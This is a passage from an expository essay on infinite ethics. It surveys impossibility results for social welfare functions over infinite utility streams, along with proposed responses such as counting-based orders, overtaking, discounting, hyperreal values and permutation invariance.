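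The mix fails Almost Weak Pareto. The streams (1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, ...) and (1/2, 3/4, 4/5, 5/6, ...) both have infimum 1/2 and supremum 1, so they get the same score, although every generation after the first is better off in the second stream. If we delete the first generation, which has 1/2 in both, the second stream scores higher. Dubey and Laguzzi use this pair to show that the mix violates stationarity, the requirement that removing an identical first generation from two streams never changes their ranking. A planner who violates stationarity may rank two futures differently merely because a period they share has passed.

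### Counting the low levels

Dubey and Laguzzi's function satisfies both stationarity and Almost Weak Pareto. On the domain 1, 2, 3, ..., it first compares how many generations in each stream have level 1, and the stream with fewer scores higher. If the numbers are equal and finite, it compares how many generations have level 2, then level 3, and so on. If the streams have not differed at any earlier level and both have infinitely many generations at the current one, the comparison stops and they tie.

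Take x = (1, 3, 3, 3, ...) and y = (1, 2, 2, 2, ...). Every generation after the first does better in x, so Almost Weak Pareto requires x to score higher. An infimum cannot detect the gain, because the lowest level is 1 in both. Counting does:

| Level | Generations in x | Generations in y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | infinitely many |
| 3 | infinitely many | 0 |

The streams tie at level 1. At level 2, x has no generations and y has infinitely many, so x scores higher and level 3 no longer matters.

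This comparison is lexicographic, but unlike the lexicographic order on pairs of real numbers, it has a numerical representation, because each count is either a whole number or infinite. We can use as benchmarks just the finite lists of whole-number counts with infinity in every later place, and there are only countably many of these. One benchmark corresponds to the stream (1, 2, 3, 3, 3, ...), which has one generation at level 1, one at level 2 and infinitely many at level 3. This benchmark lies between x and y, so the sum of halves, quarters and eighths described earlier gives x a higher score than y.

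The method also works for domains whose levels descend forever. It counts the generations at the highest levels and treats a larger count as better. Every other domain that contains no subset ordered like the integers splits into a lower part, where every set of levels has a lowest member, and an upper part, where every set has a highest. The general welfare function combines counts from both parts.

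The function on 1, 2, 3, ... is extreme as a guide to what is good. It can let a single generation decide the ranking, since it places (2, 2, 2, ...) above a stream with one generation at level 1 and all the others at level 1,000,000. It also ranks (1, 1, 1, 1, ...) and (1, 5, 1, 5, ...) as equal, because level 1 occurs infinitely often in both, so it does not register a gain to every second generation. Petri's theorem shows that some failure of this kind is unavoidable on an infinite domain.

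The table below gives the domains on which each Pareto condition is compatible with finite anonymity. Each condition applies only to changes that make no one worse off, and every domain has at least two utility levels.

| Pareto condition | Score must rise if the gains reach | A function exists on | No function exists on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | at least one generation | no domain | every domain |
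| Infinite | infinitely many generations | no domain | every domain |
| Upper-density | a set with positive upper density | no domain | every domain |
| Lower-density | a set with positive lower density | finite domains | infinite domains |
| Density-one | a set with density 1 | finite domains | infinite domains |
| Almost Weak | all but finitely many generations | domains without a copy of the integers | domains with a copy |
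| Weak | every generation | domains without a copy of the integers | domains with a copy |
| Lower-density with a minimum gain | a set with positive lower density, all by more than some common amount | bounded domains | unbounded domains |

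## What the theorem means for infinite ethics

Crespo and colleagues' theorem rules out a real-valued score but not a complete ranking, and a ranking is enough for choosing between two futures that are certain. The lack of a score matters more under uncertainty, because the usual way of comparing risky options uses numerical scores.

### Expected value

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard justification for that method. They assumed that preferences among lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes, satisfy four axioms. Completeness and transitivity mean the same as for a social welfare order. Independence requires that if lottery F is at least as good as lottery G, then a coin toss between F and any third lottery is at least as good as a coin toss between G and that third lottery. Continuity requires that if x is better than y and y is better than z, some gamble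 between x and z is exactly as good as y. Anyone whose preferences satisfy all four ranks lotteries by the expected value of some real-valued function u.

When the outcomes are utility streams, a lottery that yields the stream x for certain has expected value u(x), so u also ranks the streams and is a social welfare function. By the theorem, no social welfare function satisfies both Infinite Pareto and weak equity. Anyone who accepts those two conditions must therefore reject at least one of the four axioms.

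Requiring utilities to be bounded does not avoid the impossibility, though decision theorists often respond to infinite expected values this way. The proof uses only the utility levels 0 and 1, and the theorem rules out bounded scores as well as unbounded ones.

West (2015) drew a similar conclusion from Basu and Mitra's theorem in *Problems and Solutions in Infinite Ethics*, a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, writing that no sort of utilitarianism would work "unless we look outside the real numbers". This is right about any version that needs a real-valued total, but it is too strong if utilitarianism includes rankings that compare sums of utilities without giving each stream a total.

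Continuity is the easiest of the four axioms to doubt. *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making* describes someone who values a long and happy life so highly that they would take any gamble with a real chance of it over a middling outcome for certain. For this person, no gamble is exactly as good as the middling outcome. This attitude is more tempting when the future is endless. One might well think that any chance of (1, 1, 1, ...), with (0, 0, 0, ...) as the alternative, is better than (1, 0, 0, ...) for certain, since (1, 0, 0, ...) benefits only one generation.

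### A complete order without numbers

Svensson's proof that a complete order exists starts from the Suppes–Sen grading principle and fills in the missing comparisons. If the principle does not rank two streams x and y, the proof declares x at least as good as y. By transitivity, any stream ranked level with or above x is then at least as good as any stream ranked level with or below y. This cannot overturn an existing strict preference unless y already ranked at least as high as x, and the two were unranked. The same step works for the next unranked pair, and so on.

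There are uncountably many pairs, however, and no rule for deciding which stream in each pair should rank higher. The proof therefore relies on the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that permits infinitely many selections without a rule. Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel conjectured in 2003 that nobody could describe such an order explicitly, and two later proofs confirmed this.

Zame showed that no such order is measurable. If we drew two streams at random, choosing each generation's utility independently, the probability that the first was better than the second would not be well defined. Zame also showed that the axioms behind almost all of formal economics do not settle whether such an order exists. West's summary extends this to the full axiom of choice, which must be a mistake, since Svensson used that axiom to prove that such an order exists.

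Lauwers (2010) gives the other proof in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*. Suppose we colour every infinite set of whole numbers red or blue. The colouring is non-Ramsey if every infinite set has both red and blue infinite subsets. For example, colouring a set red when its smallest member is even, and blue otherwise, is not non-Ramsey, because all infinite subsets of the even numbers are red. Proving that non-Ramsey colourings exist requires the axiom of choice, and Lauwers proved that any complete order satisfying finite anonymity and Strong Pareto would produce one.

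The same is true of Infinite Pareto. We can show this with a construction that Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) use for a different axiom in *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders satisfying consequentialist equity*. Take an infinite set S with members s1, s2, s3, ... in increasing order. Let block 1 be the generations from s1 up to just before s2, block 2 those from s2 up to just before s3, and so on. The odd stream gives 1 to everyone in the odd-numbered blocks and 0 to everyone else. The even stream does the same for the even-numbered blocks. Colour S red if the even stream is better than the odd stream, and blue otherwise.

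Suppose S is blue, so its odd stream is at least as good as its even stream. If we keep only s2, s3, s6, s7, s10, s11 and so on, the blocks of the smaller set are old block 2, old blocks 3 to 5 together, old block 6, old blocks 7 to 9 together, and so on.

- The new even stream covers old blocks 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9, .... Compared with the old odd stream, it loses block 1 and gains blocks 4, 8, 12, .... Finitely many generations lose and infinitely many gain, so it is better by the two-level lemma.
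- The new odd stream covers old blocks 2, 6, 10, .... It is worse than the old even stream, which also covers blocks 4, 8, 12, ....

The new even stream is therefore better than the new odd stream, and the smaller set is red. If S is red, the same reasoning shows that keeping s2, s5, s6, s9, s10 and so on gives a blue subset. So every infinite set has infinite subsets of both colours.

Svensson proved that a complete ranking can satisfy both equal treatment and the Pareto principles. But nobody can describe such a ranking, so a planner could not consult it, and two people could not use it to settle a disagreement about policy.

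In their October 2026 paper, Dubey and Laguzzi proved that, under finite anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto, no welfare function exists on a domain exactly when every order satisfying the two conditions is non-constructive, meaning that it can't be explicitly described. Their November paper, which concerns Strong Equity, shows that this equivalence does not hold in general. Under Strong Equity, narrowing the gap between a worse-off and a better-off generation is an improvement as long as the worse-off one gains and stays behind. For example, moving two generations from 1 and 10 to 2 and 5 is an improvement, although the total falls.

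A function satisfying Strong Equity exists if and only if the domain is countable. Dubey and Laguzzi give an explicit function for seven utility levels. With eight, the existence of such a function implies that a non-Ramsey colouring exists, although an order can still be described explicitly. On the integers, a function exists, but neither a function nor an order can be described explicitly. The explicit orders in their paper break ties by comparing the earliest generations first, so they don't solve the problem for anyone who requires finite anonymity.

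### Overtaking

If a complete order cannot be described, one can settle for an incomplete one. The best-known candidate is the overtaking criterion, which Carl Christian von Weizsäcker introduced in 1965. It ranks x above y if the running total of x is higher at every date after some point. In their 2007 working paper, Crespo and colleagues compare (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, ...) with (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, ...). The Suppes–Sen principle leaves this pair unranked because each stream is better for infinitely many generations. The overtaking criterion ranks the first stream higher because its lead in the running total grows by one every three generations.

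Other pairs remain unranked. For x = (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and y = (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), the running totals are:

| Date | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total for x | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Total for y | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The totals are equal at every even date, so neither stream stays ahead. A variant, the catching-up criterion, ranks x higher because x is never behind and is ahead infinitely often. But it cannot rank (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, ...) against (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, ...), because each stream's total is ahead infinitely often.

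Giving up completeness does not always make a numerical representation possible. A score for an incomplete ranking must rise with every strict preference, but it can order unranked pairs in any way. On streams of zeros and ones, the discounted sum is such a score for the ranking that makes only Strong Pareto comparisons, but overtaking has no such score. If streams have two levels, and x does better than y for infinitely many generations and worse for only finitely many, then x eventually overtakes y for good. This is because, after the last generation in which x does worse, the running total of x minus that of y never falls, and it rises by the same amount each time x does better. Overtaking therefore ranks i(r) below i(r)⁺ and i(r)⁺ below i(s) whenever s is greater than r. Any score that respected these comparisons would have to jump at every r, which is impossible by the argument in the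 2009 proof.

Crespo and colleagues proved in the working paper that no function preserves overtaking, without assuming equal treatment (finite anonymity). The published article has only a weaker corollary, which covers functions that satisfy finite anonymity. That assumption is unnecessary because the overtaking criterion already ranks every pair of streams the proof compares.

### Discounting and long-run averages

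Discounting violates equal treatment of generations but has several advantages. If utilities are bounded, the discounted sum is always finite and satisfies Strong Pareto, and ranking prospects by its expected value satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Discounting also limits what the present can owe to the future, because it can rank huge sacrifices by early generations as worse even when they are improvements according to the two-level lemma. One can reply that a limit on sacrifice belongs in a theory of what people are obliged to do, and is no reason to think that later lives matter less.

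Discounting is hard to accept over long periods. At one percent a year, a unit of utility today counts for as much as about 21,000 units in a thousand years. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, adds that discounting also changes how we rank finite futures, which never posed the problem of infinite value. He considers it premature to accept this in order to solve a technical problem that may have a technical solution.

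A more defensible reason to discount is that later generations may never exist. If humanity has a fixed chance of dying out in each period, weighting generations by their probability of existing gives the same formula as ordinary discounting, without treating anyone's welfare as less important. This works when the risk is known. But Ord points out that if the risk could be anywhere between zero and some upper limit, with all values equally likely, the expected length of the future is infinite and the sums diverge again. Very low risks are unlikely, but they imply futures long enough to push the average above any finite number.

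Another way to keep real numbers is to ignore sparse gains, as Petri's long-run average does on finite domains. This also permits ordinary expected values. But changes to finitely many generations don't affect the average, so it can't help someone choose between policies that affect only the next few centuries.

### Values beyond the real numbers

Ord has worked out a way to look outside the real numbers, as West suggested. The method, which develops an approach that Marcus Pivato explored in 2008, treats the whole sequence of a stream's running totals as one number, called a hyperreal. The hyperreals extend the real numbers with infinite and infinitesimal ones. The stream (1, 1, 1, ...) has totals 1, 2, 3, ..., and its value is an infinite number written ω. The value of (2, 2, 2, ...) is 2ω, and that of (0, 1, 1, ...) is ω − 1.

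These values satisfy finite anonymity for the same reason as Petri's long-run average, and they satisfy Strong Pareto because a gain raises every total from that date on. The impossibility proof fails because it depends on the fact that the real line can contain only countably many separate intervals. The hyperreal line can contain uncountably many, since each real number is surrounded by its own interval of infinitesimally close numbers.

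Two sequences are hard to compare when neither stays ahead. The hyperreals settle such cases with an ultrafilter, a rule that classifies sets of dates as large or small. Every set that omits only finitely many dates is large. Exactly one of any set and its complement is large. Any set that contains a large set is large, and so is the overlap of two large sets. One stream is better than another if its total is higher on a large set of dates.

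The comparison of (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) with (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) depends on the ultrafilter. The first stream is better by exactly 1 if the odd dates are large, and the two are equally good if the even dates are large. No ethical consideration favours either choice, and nobody can fully specify an ultrafilter, because its existence depends on the axiom of choice. Ord prefers to accept only the comparisons that hold for every ultrafilter, which are exactly the comparisons that overtaking gives. Ranking streams with hyperreals therefore also means either leaving some pairs unranked or using a ranking that nobody can fully describe.

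Hyperreal values provide more than a ranking. Adding 7 to one generation's utility raises the value of a stream by 7 whichever ultrafilter we use, and a half chance of (1, 1, 1, ...), with zeros otherwise, is worth ω/2. Once we fix an ultrafilter, ranking lotteries with finitely many outcomes by their expected hyperreal values satisfies three of the four axioms: completeness, transitivity and independence. It violates continuity, because pω is greater than 1 for every positive real probability p, so no real probability of (1, 1, 1, ...) is exactly as good as (1, 0, 0, ...) for certain. Ord is willing either to drop continuity or to allow infinitesimal probabilities, since a 1/ω chance of (1, 1, 1, ...) would be worth exactly 1. If we drop continuity, any positive real chance of such an endless gain, however small, outweighs a guaranteed benefit to any finite number of generations.

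### Rearranging infinitely many generations

Hyperreal values and overtaking both depend on when people live, even though both satisfy finite anonymity. Moving the generations to new dates, in the same way in both streams, can turn the earlier pair (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, ...) into (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, ...). Every generation has the same utilities as before, but overtaking now ranks the second stream higher. If Ramsey's objection was that a person's date of birth should not matter, finite anonymity does not fully answer it.

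Requiring indifference to every infinite rearrangement would contradict the Pareto principles, so the dispute is about how much indifference to require. Even two rearrangements that each move people by only one place can conflict with Strong Pareto when combined. In the stream (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...), swapping generations 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and so on gives (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...). Then swapping 2 and 3, 4 and 5, 6 and 7, and so on gives (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...), which is the original stream with a gain to generation 1. Strong Pareto is compatible with indifference to either set of swaps, but not to both.

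Someone who wants to keep Strong Pareto and allow as many rearrangements as possible must therefore choose which ones to allow. Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams*, studied the largest groups of rearrangements in which every generation returns to its starting place after finitely many repetitions, and found that they also involve ultrafilters. Petri studied a different compromise, bounded anonymity, which allows infinite rearrangements that do not move generations too far. The long-run average is compatible with both sets of neighbour swaps because the gain to generation 1 does not affect it.

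Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, replace indifference with a consistency condition called Permutation Invariance. If x is at least as good as y, this must remain true when we apply the same rearrangement, finite or infinite, to both streams. Overtaking violates the condition, as the reversed pair shows.

Permutation Invariance is compatible with the Pareto principles, but together they rule out a complete order, even one without numbers or an explicit description. Let x be (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and y be (0, 1, 0, 1, ...). If x were better, swapping neighbours in both streams would make y better, a contradiction. For the same reason, y cannot be better. Now suppose x and y were equally good, and let z have ones only at generations 1, 5, 9 and so on. By Infinite Pareto x is better than z, so y would also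 be better than z. But y and z each have infinitely many ones, with none at the same date, so some rearrangement turns each into the other. Applying it to both would make z better than y, which is again a contradiction, so x and y must be unranked.

Goodman and Lederman also show how much ranking remains possible. On streams of zeros and ones, the most complete ranking that satisfies Strong Pareto and their condition places x at least as high as y exactly when only finitely many generations do worse in x than in y and at least as many do better. It leaves two streams unranked whenever infinitely many generations do better in each. For example, it doesn't rank a stream that repeats 1, 1, 1, 0 against one that repeats 0, 0, 0, 1, though many people would find them easy to compare.

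Whether this is acceptable depends on whether the order of generations should count in the comparison. A decision made today has a natural starting point in time, and a defender of overtaking can say that adding up utilities from that point favours nobody. The defence is weaker if infinitely many people live at once, spread through an infinite universe. Ord can extend the hyperreal method to that case only by choosing a point in space and summing outwards from it, and there is no physical reason to prefer one point to another.
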